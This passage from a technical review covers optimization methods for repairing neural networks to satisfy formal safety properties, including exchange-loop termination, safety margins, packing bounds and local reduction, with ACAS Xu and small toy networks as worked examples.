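*Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions* (Shapiro, 2008) gives the standard terms for this difference. A problem is reducible if some finite subset of its constraints gives the same optimal cost as the full set. It is discretizable if finite subsets can give optimal costs as close to that of the full set as one likes. The one-weight network problem is discretizable but not reducible.

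The parabola example from the account of the loop is reducible, but the loop still ran forever. The single cut from x = 1/3 gives the optimal cost of −1/6, but the loop never generates it. Even that cut might not be enough to end the loop, because every point on its boundary inside the square has the same cost and only one of them is safe.

According to Shapiro, a convex problem with n variables and a strictly safe point needs at most n constraints to determine its optimal objective value, provided that the input set is compact and the safety value is continuous. One cut would therefore be enough for the one-weight network, which is strictly safe at θ = 0, if its problem were convex, but it is not. At x = 1/8, the safety value falls as θ rises to 1/4 and then levels off, whereas convexity would require it to keep falling at least as steeply. Such kinks also violate the Clarke regularity that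 Bigi and Tomassini's theorem requires.

### Repairing all the weights at once

Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop must stop when it repairs all of a network's weights jointly over a bounded input set. This is the usual case in practice, and they acknowledged in their conference talk that their theory does not yet cover it. The corner argument fails because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move as the weights change. Their example of an endless run does not apply either, because its counterexamples go to infinity, which is impossible in a bounded set. The one-weight network shows that a run can be endless even if its counterexamples converge.

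The one-weight example keeps the other 16 weights fixed, so it does not settle the joint case. A different objective extends the example to all 17 weights. Every weight can now change, and the objective is |θ − 1| plus ten times the sum of the absolute changes in the other 16. Any repair with an objective value below 3/4 must change those 16 weights by less than 0.075 in total. In that range, the safety value changes by less than five times their total change.

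Changing the other weights by a total of d could therefore raise the largest safe θ by less than 5d. This lowers the objective by less than 5d, while the weight changes add 10d to it, so the best repair is still θ = 1/4 with everything else unchanged. Values of θ slightly above 1/4 still give a lower objective, and some of them satisfy any finite list of cuts. A loop with exact solvers therefore never stops in this case.

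This rules out a guarantee that holds for every network and every cost. It does not settle whether a guarantee exists for the costs that repair tools normally use, such as the training loss or the unweighted distance from the original weights. Nor does it show that repairs of real networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, run forever.

No later paper appears to have resolved the question. The closest is *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, which studies whether a network can be repaired by changing at most k weights. For real-valued weights and piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, this is a question of the form "are there weights such that for all inputs …", written with polynomial inequalities. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any such question in finitely many steps, though usually far too slowly to be practical. In principle, then, a finite procedure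 can decide whether a repair exists, even where the exchange loop never stops.

If the weights can take only finitely many values, the loop must stop, because each cut removes the network that produced it and no network can appear twice. This holds even with an early-exit verifier, provided the outer solver satisfies every cut. Finiteness also lets an exhaustive version of the procedure by Kresse and colleagues find a repair whenever their model of the system allows one. But an ACAS Xu network with 8-bit weights has more than 10³²⁰⁰⁰ possible weight settings, too many to give a useful limit on the number of rounds.

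Computers store weights with finite precision, so rounding can end a run that would continue forever in exact arithmetic. In standard single precision, θ in the one-weight run becomes exactly 1/4 in round 26, and the run stops with a safe network. If the computer always rounded up instead, θ would get stuck at the next representable number above 1/4 and the network would remain unsafe.

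## Making the loop end with a tolerance or a safety margin

The exchange loop can run forever, getting closer to a safe network without producing one. One remedy is to stop the loop once the worst violation falls below a tolerance. Another is to add a safety margin, which makes every cut slightly stricter than the property requires. The same counting argument limits the number of cuts in both cases, but only the margin guarantees that the final network is safe.

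### How many networks fit in a ball

Mutapcic and Boyd stop their loop when no input violates the property by more than a tolerance V. Suppose the loop has added K cuts without reaching that point. Compare any network θₖ from the run with a later one, θⱼ. At the worst input xₖ for θₖ, the safety value was below −V. The later network satisfies the cut from xₖ, so

g(θⱼ,xₖ) − g(θₖ,xₖ) > V.

Suppose the weights lie in a ball of radius R and the safety value is Lipschitz in the weights with constant L. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the safety value by at most L·d, so θₖ and θⱼ are more than V/L apart. The same is true of every pair of networks in the run.

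Now draw a ball of radius V/(2L) around each of the K networks. These balls cannot overlap, because each radius is half the minimum distance between centres. They all fit inside a ball of radius R + V/(2L). With p weights, volume grows as the p-th power of the radius, so

K·(V/(2L))ᵖ ≤ (R + V/(2L))ᵖ,

which gives

K ≤ (1 + 2RL/V)ᵖ.

Mutapcic and Boyd print RL/V instead of 2RL/V because they draw balls of *diameter* V/L but use the volume of balls of *radius* V/L. Their bound is too small even in one dimension. The points −1, 0 and 1 lie in a ball of radius 1 and are more than 0.9 apart, but with V/L = 0.9 the printed formula gives a maximum of only 2.1 points. The corrected formula gives 3.2.

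The argument does not use convexity or the cost J, so the outer solution does not have to be optimal, even locally. The new weights only have to stay in the ball and satisfy every earlier cut. The counterexample does not have to be the worst one, as long as its violation exceeds V. An early-exit verifier can therefore supply the cuts if it checks the relaxed property g ≥ −V.

### What a tolerance accepts

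A network that passes with a tolerance may still be unsafe. The one-weight network from the previous section, with output |2x − θ| − θ + 1/4, is safe only for θ ≤ 1/4. With a tolerance of 0.01, the loop stops after 7 cuts at θ ≈ 0.2559. The output is negative for every input between 0.125 and about 0.131, so a complete verifier would reject this network.

Tolerances are nonetheless standard in optimization. Turan and colleagues include one in their statement of Blankenship and Falk's algorithm, so the point it returns may violate the constraints by up to that tolerance. In many engineering problems a violation of 0.0001 does not matter, but a violation of any size invalidates a safety certificate.

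In convex problems such as the last-layer repairs, a slightly unsafe solution is easy to correct by mixing it with a strictly safe network. Mutapcic and Boyd show that if the strictly safe network has worst-case value s and its cost is C higher than that of the lowest-cost network without any cuts, a tolerance of V adds at most V·C/s to the cost of the best repair. In the earlier example with two cuts, C is 4.36 and s is 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.001 adds less than 0.009. When several layers change at once, the mixture may be unsafe, so this correction is not available.

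### A margin on every cut

With a margin ε, the cut from a counterexample xₖ becomes

g(θ,xₖ) ≥ ε,

while the loop still accepts a network as soon as its worst-case value is at least zero. The safety value at xₖ was negative for θₖ and is at least ε for every later network. It therefore changes by more than ε, and the packing argument gives the same bound with ε in place of V:

K ≤ (1 + 2RL/ε)ᵖ.

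When the loop stops, the network satisfies the original property at every input. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.01, each cut moves the weight from θₖ to θₖ/2 + 0.12, compared with θₖ/2 + 0.125 for ordinary cuts:

| Cuts | θ, ordinary cuts | Worst-case value | θ, margin 0.01 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.62 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | −0.0938 | 0.335 | −0.085 |
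| 5 | 0.2734 | −0.0234 | 0.2638 | −0.0138 |
| 6 | 0.2617 | −0.0117 | 0.2519 | −0.0019 |
| 7 | 0.2559 | −0.0059 | 0.2459 | 0.0041 |

The loop with the margin reaches a safe network after 7 cuts, at θ ≈ 0.2459, close to the optimum of 0.25. The packing bound, with R = 1/2 and L = 2, is 201 cuts.

The loop ends because the cuts require more than the verifier does. A tool that tightens the property for both removes that difference. If the verifier also required the one-weight network to have a worst-case value of at least 0.01, θ would approach 0.24 forever without reaching it.

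The margin also works with an early-exit verifier, since the argument requires only that each counterexample has a negative safety value. Without the margin, slight counterexamples kept the loop running forever on the network θ − x, whose output must be at least zero for x from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, a counterexample x gives the cut θ ≥ x + 0.05. Every counterexample is larger than the current θ, so each cut raises θ by more than 0.05. Starting from 0, θ reaches 1 within 20 cuts and ends no higher than 1.05, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. The packing bound here is 21 cuts, so it can be almost exact in one dimension.

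Continuity is enough to prove that the loop ends, even without a Lipschitz constant. If the weights and inputs lie in compact sets and a run with a margin never ends, some subsequence of its weights and counterexamples converges to limits θ* and x*. Each network in the subsequence has a negative safety value at its own counterexample, and the next network in the subsequence has a value of at least ε there. By continuity, both values would converge to g(θ*,x*), which is impossible because they are always more than ε apart. *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* uses continuity to prove that the loop ends after finitely many iterations for convex problems, even when the solvers are approximate and the loop discards some old cuts.

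### What the margin costs

The outer solver must always be able to satisfy the tightened cuts. If some network in Θ is safe by at least ε, suitable weights exist in every round, though training may still fail to find them. Otherwise, the tightened cuts may become impossible to satisfy together, even when some network in Θ satisfies the original property.

The tightened cuts also exclude networks that are safe by less than ε, so the loop may no longer return the best repair. If the outer problems are solved globally, the returned network's objective value lies between J*, the value for the best repair, and the value for the best network that is safe by at least ε. In the one-weight example, these limits are 0.75 and 0.76, and the returned network's value is 0.754.

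For convex problems, *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* shows that requiring a safety margin of ε raises the minimum of J by at most a constant times ε if J is Lipschitz. The proof mixes the best repair with a network that is safe by a larger margin ε*. Giving that network a weight of ε/ε* makes the mixture safe by at least ε and keeps it within ε/ε* times the diameter of Θ from the best repair. In the last-layer example with two cuts, requiring a margin of 0.01 raises the minimum of J from 0.275 to 0.282.

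Without convexity, requiring even a tiny margin can greatly increase the minimum objective value. The same paper gives an example with one variable θ between −2 and 2. In repair notation, the safety value is 1 − θ² for θ between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Every θ is safe, but those outside the interval from −1 to 1 have no margin. If the θ that minimizes the objective lies outside that interval, any positive ε excludes it, and the minimum can rise by an arbitrarily large amount.

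Real specifications can cause the same difficulty. For example, a robustness specification might cover two similar images of different digits, with input regions that overlap. At an input in both regions, a network can meet both requirements only by scoring the two digits equally, so no network can satisfy the specification with a positive margin.

Property φ2 of ACAS Xu avoids this problem because changing the bias of the "clear of conflict" score shifts every safety value equally. Lowering that bias by ε in the best repair makes the network safe by a margin of ε and moves it at most ε farther from the original weights. A margin of 0.0001 therefore adds at most 0.0001 to the smallest possible distance, if the limit on the weights allows the change. This holds even though the problem is nonconvex.

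### Why the bound is a poor forecast

The packing bound is enormous for a whole network. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights, so with RL/ε = 10 the bound is 21¹³³⁰⁵, which has about 17,600 digits. A ratio of 10 is very optimistic. With the earlier layer-by-layer estimate of L (about 6 × 10²³), a radius R of 16 and a margin ε of 0.0001, the bound has about 390,000 digits.

Mutapcic and Boyd say the usual number of rounds is "vastly smaller" than their bound, and their antenna design needed only 20. The network repairs by Boetius and colleagues did not take very many rounds either.

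The bound is large because it assumes that each cut excludes only a small ball of weights, though many cuts exclude far more. If the problem is convex and the repair minimizes the squared distance from the original weights, the step-length argument for last-layer repairs gives a much smaller bound. With a margin, every step is longer than ε/L, and if some network within distance R is safe by ε, the squared distance never exceeds R². There can therefore be at most (RL/ε)² cuts, regardless of the number of weights. If RL/ε is 10, the limit is 100 cuts.

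Nonconvex problems can need exponentially many cuts even with exact solvers. In one artificial example, a ReLU network has p inputs between −1 and 1 and p adjustable biases θ₁, …, θₚ, and its output is the largest of the differences |xᵢ − θᵢ|. The network is safe if its output is at least 1 for every input, which is true exactly when some bias is at least 2 in absolute value. All the biases start at zero, and the objective is to minimize the largest change in any of them.

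Each tightened cut excludes a cube of weights with side length 2(1 + ε). The unsafe weights with lower objective values fill a cube with side length 4, and the excluded cubes must cover all of it before a global solver returns a safe network. This takes at least (2/(1 + ε))ᵖ cuts, which is more than 850,000 for p = 20 biases and ε = 0.01.

The number of inputs gives another limit, which is much smaller for networks like ACAS Xu. In any round, the current network has a safety value of at least ε at every earlier counterexample and a negative value at the new one. If the safety value changes by at most M per unit of distance between inputs, for all weights in Θ, the new counterexample is more than ε/M away from all the others. For n inputs in a ball of radius r, the packing argument then gives

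K ≤ (1 + 2rM/ε)ⁿ.

With five inputs and rM/ε = 10, this bound is about 4.1 million, instead of a number with 17,600 digits. For ACAS Xu, a layer-by-layer estimate of M, under the same assumptions as the estimate of L, gives a bound with 121 digits instead of 390,000, which is still useless as a forecast. For images with 784 pixels, even rM/ε = 10 gives a bound with more than 1,000 digits. In the worst case, the loop would build a fine grid of test inputs one point at a time.

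### Shrinking the margin to bracket the optimum

Global optimization methods use a series of shrinking margins to get close to the best repair. The method that Alexander Mitsos published in 2011 combines two versions of the loop:

1. A loop with ordinary cuts produces lower bounds on J*.
2. A loop with cuts tightened by ε looks for safe networks. The cost of any safe network it finds is an upper bound on J*.
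3. After finding a safe network, or if the tightened cuts are incompatible, the method reduces ε and continues.
4. The method stops when the two bounds are close enough.

Harwood and colleagues' counterexample affects only the lower bounds, and they confirm that the procedure for upper bounds still works. It remains an effective global method when combined with lower bounds from either Blankenship and Falk's loop or Harwood and colleagues' corrected procedure.

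The one-weight network shows how the bounds close in. In this table, each run with a margin starts from an empty list, and the lower bound comes from the ordinary loop after the same number of cuts:

| Margin ε | Cuts | Lower bound | Cost of safe network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.7031 | 0.7969 | 0.0938 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.7441 | 0.7541 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.7493 | 0.7503 | 0.0010 |

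After the last run, the user has a safe network and knows that no other repair has an objective value more than 0.001 lower. For convex problems, *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* also describes a simpler method that finishes one run before starting the next with a smaller margin. The user can calculate the number of runs in advance from the algorithm's inputs.

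According to Turan and colleagues, Tsoukalas and Rustem, also in 2011, instead treated the violation and the cost as competing objectives. One way to get a bracket from this is to choose a target cost c and minimise the larger of J(θ) − c and the worst violation on the current list. If the minimum is positive, no safe network has a cost of c or less, so c is a lower bound. If the result is a verified safe network with a cost of at most c, then c is an upper bound. Raising or lowering the target narrows the bracket.

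The lower end of the bracket is valid only if the outer problems are solved globally, since a local minimiser can have a higher objective value than the best repair. The upper end is valid whichever solver is used, because any network verified as safe is itself a repair with that objective value. A gradient-based tool can therefore shrink its margin to look for repairs with lower objective values, but it can't bound how far its repair is from the best one.

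Even with global solvers, the gap closes only if networks with a positive margin can have objective values arbitrarily close to that of the best repair. In the earlier example where the best weights have no margin, the upper bound stays too high however small ε becomes.

### Margins in repair tools

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' published algorithm for *SpecRepair* has no margin, because training can end with a safety value of exactly zero at every listed counterexample. The loop in their tool still ends because the tool stops after a fixed number of repair steps, even if the repair has not succeeded.

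Boetius and colleagues added a constant of 0.0001 to *SpecRepair*'s cuts, and it acts as a margin. They set no limit on the number of rounds in their network repairs, and they ask why the loop ends in practice even with an early-exit verifier. The margin is part of the answer, because the loop has to end if the weights stay bounded, training reaches the margin at every counterexample, and the verifier accepts networks at zero. This does not explain why so few rounds are enough.

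The tool by Zavatteri and colleagues usually uses training targets with no margin, but moving them slightly into the allowed set would add one. ProF and ReachECO do not rely on a margin to terminate.

### Choosing ε

The margin should be larger than the numerical errors of the training software and the verifier. Otherwise, the network may appear to satisfy a cut by the required margin during training but violate it when the verifier evaluates the network. A margin of 0.0001 is no larger than the verification competition's tolerance for counterexamples, so it leaves little room for rounding differences between the two programs.

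The margin must also be small enough for some network to achieve. The worst-case value of any verified safe network, even one with a constant output, is certain to be achievable.

Rescaling a classifier's scores also rescales its safety values, so a user can't judge whether a margin of 0.01 is large or small without knowing the typical size of the scores. For ACAS Xu, a margin of 0.001 is small compared with the average change of about 0.1 that *SpecRepair* made to the scores.

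How much a small margin slows the loop depends on the verifier. When the verifier returns exact worst inputs, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 in the one-weight example raises the number of cuts from 7 to 13. With an early-exit verifier on the network θ − x, the loop can take up to 10,000 cuts at a margin of 0.0001, but at most 20 at a margin of 0.05. This is a good reason to start with a larger margin when using an early-exit verifier.

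Training should continue until every listed counterexample has a safety value of at least ε, or some fixed fraction of ε. If the safety values reach only ε/2, the bounds hold with ε/2 in place of ε. If training repeatedly fails, the user can halve ε and keep the counterexamples already found, since they still give valid cuts with the smaller margin. The final verification must check the original property, with zero as the threshold.

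## Following the worst input as the weights change: local reduction

Adding a margin ensures that the exchange loop ends, but it may still need many cuts. Each cut constrains the network at one fixed input, and the worst input usually moves when the weights change. Local reduction instead writes the worst input as a function of the weights and imposes the constraint at that moving input. Where this works, a few Newton steps can replace dozens of cuts.

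### How slowly ordinary cuts converge

In the earlier test problem from Turan and colleagues, the loop needs 27 cuts, although one would be enough. The problem minimizes 10 − θ over a single variable θ between 0 and 6, and the cut from an input x between 2 and 6 allows values of θ up to about x. The loop is slow because the worst input always lies just below the current θ, so each cut lowers θ by less than 0.2. In round 20 the objective is 7.12, still 11 percent below the optimal 8.

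In tests by Turan and colleagues, better-chosen fixed cuts usually reduced the number of rounds but saved hardly any time, because finding the cuts took about as long as the rounds they replaced.

Convergence is linear if the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. In the one-weight network, the error halves each round, so it takes 20 cuts to bring θ within a millionth of the best repair. Convergence is quadratic if each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. The number of correct digits then roughly doubles each round, so an error of 0.01 can become 0.0001 and then 0.00000001.

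For convex problems, Flinth and colleagues report that adding only the worst input each round guarantees that the error in the objective is at most proportional to 1/k after k rounds. They prove linear convergence for a version that adds every locally worst input that violates the constraint. The linear rate begins only after an unknown number of rounds, and it requires finitely many worst inputs at the solution, with the constraint function strictly curved at each.

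Without convexity, the number of fixed cuts needed can grow exponentially, as it did for the network with p adjustable biases. In a similar example from Turan and colleagues, the p weights θ each lie between −1 and 1, and the cost is lowest at the corners of this cube. The weights are safe if their squares add up to at most p − 1. Each input x on the sphere of radius √(p − 1) gives the cut x·θ ≤ p − 1. A cut removes at most one corner, so the loop needs 2ᵖ cuts to remove them all, which is more than a million for p = 20. A single constraint is enough if its input moves with the weights so that it always points in the same direction as θ.

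### Writing the worst input as a function of the weights

López and Still describe local reduction as a loop with four steps:

1. For the current weights, find all the locally worst inputs x₁, …, x_r, meaning those with a lower safety value than any other input nearby.
2. Express each one as a function xⱼ(θ) that gives its position when the weights change slightly.
3. Replace the infinitely many constraints by the r constraints Gⱼ(θ) = g(θ, xⱼ(θ)) ≥ 0.
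4. Take one or more steps of a Newton-type solver on this finite problem, then return to step 1.

Step 2 relies on the implicit function theorem. Suppose that a worst input lies inside X, away from its limits. The slope of g with respect to the input is then zero there. When the weights change, the input has to move so that this slope stays zero. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of g with respect to the input, and let M contain the mixed derivatives, which describe how the input slope changes with the weights. If H is invertible, the theorem says that xⱼ(θ) exists near the current weights and has the derivative

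x′(θ) = −H⁻¹M.

The gradient of the reduced constraint is simpler than one might expect. Moving an input slightly away from a minimum does not change g to first order, so

∇Gⱼ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, xⱼ(θ)),

which is the gradient of the ordinary cut at the same input. The movement first appears in the second derivative, which is that of the ordinary cut minus x′ᵀHx′. An ordinary cut therefore has the right value and slope at the current weights but the wrong curvature, and it becomes inaccurate as the weights move away.

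The earlier two-weight problem has the safety value v − 2ux + x². Its second derivative in x is 2 and its mixed derivative in x and u is −2, so x′ = 1 and the worst input moves by the same amount as u. Substituting x = u gives the reduced constraint v − u² ≥ 0. Local reduction uses the parabola v = u² directly instead of the tangents to it that the ordinary cuts gave.

At the best repair, the slope of the cost balances a multiple λ of the slope of the constraint. This gives three equations for u, v and λ, which Newton's method solves by repeatedly replacing them with linear approximations. Starting from the exchange loop's round 2 weights, (1/2, 0), with λ = 1, Newton's method moves the weights to (1/4, 0), then to (1/3, 5/48), and then to the exact solution, (1/3, 1/9), which the exchange loop never reaches.

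### Conditions for the reduction

López and Still assume the following at every input where the safety value is zero at the solution:

- The limits of the input set that hold with equality there have linearly independent slopes. A box always satisfies this.
- If the input lies at a limit, the safety value rises at a nonzero rate as the input moves away from that limit into X. This is called strict complementarity.
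- In every direction that these limits leave free, the safety value curves upwards.

Under these conditions there are finitely many such inputs, and each moves smoothly with the weights. Near the solution, the reduced problem then has the same safe weights as the original. *Primal-dual path following method for nonlinear semi-infinite programs with semi-definite constraints* (2018) uses the same reduction for problems that also constrain a matrix, and notes that standard solvers are "conceptually applicable" to the reduced problem. In practice, the software must track the functions xⱼ(θ) numerically because no formula for them is available.

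Fast convergence also requires two conditions on the weights. The gradients of the reduced constraints that are zero at the solution must be linearly independent, and the cost minus the weighted constraints must curve upwards along directions that keep those constraints at zero. Still's *Generalized Semi-Infinite Programming* proves that Newton's method then converges quadratically from any starting point close enough to the solution. A quasi-Newton method, which only estimates the second derivatives, converges superlinearly, which is faster than any linear rate.

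The system of equations has only slightly more unknowns than the repair problem. For an ACAS Xu network with three worst inputs away from their limits, there are 13,323 unknowns: 13,305 weights, three multipliers and five coordinates for each of the three inputs. The full matrix of second derivatives has about 177 million entries, which fits in the memory of an ordinary computer. Much larger networks would need a quasi-Newton method that avoids storing the matrix.

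López and Still cite a theorem that, among infinitely differentiable problems, those that satisfy these conditions at every feasible point contain an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change to a smooth problem can therefore make it satisfy them. However, the given network may not be able to produce the changed safety value, so the theorem does not prove that typical networks satisfy the conditions.

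### Adding the movement to ordinary cuts

Newton's method needs a good starting point, which the exchange loop can supply, but it is hard to know when to switch. Flinth and colleagues, who combine the two approaches for convex problems, know of no way to tell in advance whether the starting point is good enough. In practice, users switch when the number of points has stayed the same for a few rounds.

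Seidel and Küfer avoid the switch by using both kinds of constraint in every round. Their method keeps all the ordinary cuts and adds one extra constraint from the latest worst input xₖ. In the notation of repair, this constraint approximates the moving input by a straight line,

x̄(θ) = xₖ + x′(θₖ)(θ − θₖ),

and requires g(θ, x̄(θ)) ≥ 0, with a correction if xₖ lies at a limit of the input set. The next round replaces the extra constraint with a new one but keeps the cuts. The cuts ensure that limit points are safe, and the extra constraint provides the speed.

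If the weights move by a distance d, the straight-line approximation predicts the worst input with an error at most proportional to d². Because g is flat around its minimum, the resulting error in the safety value is at most proportional to the square of that error, or d⁴.

Seidel and Küfer prove that for all sufficiently late rounds

‖θₖ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ C·‖θₖ − θ*‖²

for some constant C. They assume that:

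- g and the functions that define the input set are three times continuously differentiable, and J is twice continuously differentiable;
- every outer solution is stationary and the weights converge to θ*;
- the conditions on the worst inputs hold at θ*, and some direction in weight space raises the safety value at all inputs where it is zero;
- θ* is strongly stable, meaning that a slight change to the problem leaves exactly one stationary point nearby;
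- each property has a single worst input at θ*, with a safety value of zero.

They call the assumption of a single worst input more restrictive than the other assumptions. A repaired classifier may well touch the safety boundary at several images at once. Treating each image's region as a separate property helps, but one region can still contain several worst inputs.

Their main test was to find the largest ellipse that fits in a triangle, a problem with five variables and one infinite family of constraints for each side. The table shows the distance from the known solution.

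| Round | Ordinary cuts only | With the extra constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.548 | 2.548 |
| 1 | 3.498 | 2.156 |
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.00001 |
| 14 | 0.00005 | – |

The extra constraints reduced the total time from 2.06 to 0.74 seconds. On a version of the two-weight problem with u² in place of u, the method took 4 rounds to come within a millionth of the solution, while ordinary cuts need about 20. Both problems are tiny, and Seidel and Küfer use the ellipse only to give an impression of the possible speed-up.

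### Keeping the moving input inside the input set

The straight line x̄(θ) can leave the input set, and the property does not apply to inputs outside it. The extra constraint may then exclude safe networks. For example, the one-weight network has output |2x − θ| − θ + 1/4, and its worst input is x = θ/2. If x must lie between 0.3 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, the worst input stays at 0.3 once θ falls below 0.6, and the network is safe for θ ≤ 0.425.

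From θ = 1, the extra constraint continues to follow x = θ/2 and requires θ ≤ 0.25. A loop that stops at the first safe network returns 0.25, although 0.425 is safe and much closer to the original weight. One more round would correct this by replacing the extra constraint with the one from x = 0.3.

Turan and colleagues use Djelassi's version, which moves x̄(θ) back to the nearest point of the input set whenever it leaves the set. The constraint then always applies to an input in the set, so it cannot exclude a safe network, and a global solution of the outer problem still gives a valid lower bound on the cost. In the example, this version finds 0.425 directly. One such moving constraint was also enough for the test problem that needed 27 fixed cuts.

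These constraints are harder to solve because moving the input back to the set introduces new kinks. Turan and colleagues tested four methods that also optimise the coefficients of the straight line. All four reduced the number of rounds from 18 to 2 on one problem, but three of the four ran out of time on each of two problems with only six variables.

### Smooth networks

A network with smooth activation functions can satisfy the conditions on the worst inputs. For example, in the two neurons that form the V of the one-weight network, we can replace max(0, z) with ln(1 + e¹⁰⁰ᶻ)/100, a smooth function that stays within 0.007 of it. The worst input is still θ/2, where the second derivative of the safety value is 200 and the mixed derivative is −100. The theorem therefore gives x′ = 1/2, which matches the derivative of θ/2. The reduced constraint becomes 0.264 − θ ≥ 0.

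The conditions can still fail for a smooth network. If its output is nearly constant around the worst input, H is close to singular, and a slight change in the weights can move the worst input a long way. As noted earlier, φ2 also still has kinks where scores tie, and the inner problem is harder to solve exactly.

### ReLU networks and worst inputs at corners

The safety value of a ReLU network is normally piecewise linear in the input, so its second derivatives are zero inside each piece and do not exist at the bends. The curvature condition therefore fails whenever the worst input has a free direction within a piece.

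The safety value may have no curvature at the worst input. With n inputs, n bends or input limits can meet at a corner and fix all n coordinates. Turan and colleagues state a sensitivity theorem for this case that requires no curvature. The bends and limits must be independent, and the safety value must rise at a nonzero rate along every edge of the piece leading away from the corner. The corner then moves smoothly with the weights, as long as no other neuron switches on or off.

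To compute its movement, write the n conditions that fix the corner as u(θ,x) = 0. Each entry of u is either the number that enters a neuron at its switching point or the distance to an input limit. If A is the matrix of slopes of u with respect to x, then

x′(θ) = −A⁻¹·∂u/∂θ and ∇G(θ) = ∇_θ g + ∇ₓg·x′(θ),

where the derivatives of g come from any one of the linear pieces that meet at the corner. The term with x′ does not disappear here, because g is not flat at a corner. Still derives the same extra term for problems in which the index set depends on the variables. A linear piece of the network is such a set, since its edges move when the weights change.

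The network a + bx + c·max(0, px + q) from the last-layer repair shows how much this term can matter. After the first cut, the weights are a = 0.8, b = −1.7, c = 0.9, p = 2 and q = −1. The worst input is the bend at x = 1/2, where the output is −0.05. Raising q by a small amount δ moves the bend to the left by δ/2. On the left piece, q has no direct effect and the slope in x is −1.7, so the derivative of the worst-case value with respect to q is

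0 + (−1.7)·(−1/2) = 0.85.

On the right piece the direct effect is 0.9 and the slope in x is 0.1, which gives 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 again.

If the input stays fixed at 1/2, the slope with respect to q is 0 in one direction and 0.9 in the other. Training software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at its switching point to zero, so the slope it computes would give no reason to change q. The correct derivative shows that raising q by 0.05/0.85, or about 0.059, is enough. The bend moves to x ≈ 0.47, where the output is now zero, and the network is safe on the whole interval. The total squared change from the original weights is 0.2735, slightly less than the 0.275 for the best last-layer repair.

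For an ACAS Xu network, the calculation takes little compute. Five conditions fix a corner, so the gradient requires solving one system of five linear equations and running at most six passes of backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients. One pass is for the safety value and the others are for the neurons at their switching points.

If the input limits alone determine the corner, x′ is zero, so the moving constraint is the same as an ordinary cut and local reduction adds nothing. This can happen in image robustness when every pixel of the worst image is at its limit.

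The conditions can also fail at the solution. The best last-layer repair in the same example has weights (0.85, −1.7, 0.85), and its output is zero for every x from 1/2 to 1. These infinitely many inputs tie for the worst, so the standard conditions do not hold. A solver can still keep one constraint for each end of the flat piece, because a linear function that is non-negative at both ends is non-negative between them.

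The choice of objective J can also make the condition on the curvature in weight space fail. If J depends only on the function that the network computes, two ReLU layers can be rescaled without changing J, which gives a curve of equally good weights. Using the distance from the original weights as J usually avoids this.

### One step on the one-weight network

With inputs between 0 and 1 again, the worst input of the one-weight network is the point where two neurons switch, at 2x − θ = 0. Both neurons switch there for every θ, so they count as one bend, which is enough to fix a single input. The formula gives x′ = 1/2, and the reduced constraint is

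G(θ) = 1/4 − θ ≥ 0.

At the original weight θ = 1, G is −3/4 and its slope is −1. One Newton step therefore lowers θ by 3/4 to 1/4, which is exactly the best repair because G is linear.

The result is also the global minimiser, because the moving input θ/2 lies between 0 and 1 for every allowed θ, so the constraint never excludes a safe network. A margin is still advisable, since the worst-case value is exactly zero and rounding could make it negative. Requiring G(θ) ≥ 0.001 gives θ = 0.249.

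### When the worst input jumps

Local reduction follows an input only while it remains locally worst. Consider the network N(x) = θx for inputs between 0 and 1, with the requirement that the output be at most x/2. The safety value is (1/2 − θ)x. The worst input is x = 0 when θ is below 1/2, and it jumps to x = 1 when θ passes 1/2. A solver that starts with θ below 1/2 and follows only x = 0 always finds a safety value of zero there, so it does not detect that the network becomes unsafe when θ passes 1/2.

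Such jumps can happen in many ways in deep ReLU networks. A neuron elsewhere in the network may switch and remove the corner that the solver is following, or an input that was safe by a wide margin may become the worst. In the example with the bend at 1/2, the slope to the right of the bend was only 0.1. Lowering p from 2 to below 1.89 makes that slope negative, and the worst input jumps to x = 1.

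Finding all the locally worst inputs is another obstacle. A network with 300 neurons has an enormous number of possible activation patterns, and many of its linear pieces may contain a local minimum. Near the solution, only the minima with a safety value close to zero matter, but a verifier that returns one counterexample does not provide the rest.

A complete verifier must therefore check the final weights over the whole input set. If it finds a counterexample, the solver can add it as an ordinary cut and continue. For ReLU networks, the solver could combine the methods by running the exchange loop until the same neurons switch at the worst input for several rounds, and only then adding a constraint for the moving corner. The set of switching neurons could still change later, so this rule provides no guarantee.

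### Uses in control

No one appears to have used local reduction to repair a neural network or to enforce safety constraints on a learned controller. Searching for the term can also turn up other methods. For example, *Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems* (2023) calls its method "local reduction", but the method repeatedly solves the problem with finite subsets of the constraints, which makes it a form of the exchange loop.

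The nearest application is a conventional robot controller. Gao, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control*, require every point of a robot's body to stay clear of every obstacle. For each nearby obstacle point, the controller finds the closest point of the robot, replaces the infinitely many constraints with one linearised constraint at that point, and solves the resulting finite problem. It repeats these steps as the planned path changes. The controller ran 20 times per second on a real mobile robot and steered it through narrow corridors.

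Gao and colleagues obtained this speed partly by representing obstacles as individual points from a laser scanner, because this satisfies the regularity conditions for local reduction. Unions of general convex shapes do not, and neither does a map of distances to the nearest obstacle, which has kinks where two obstacles are equally close. Network repair allows less freedom in this choice, because the trained network already determines where the kinks are.
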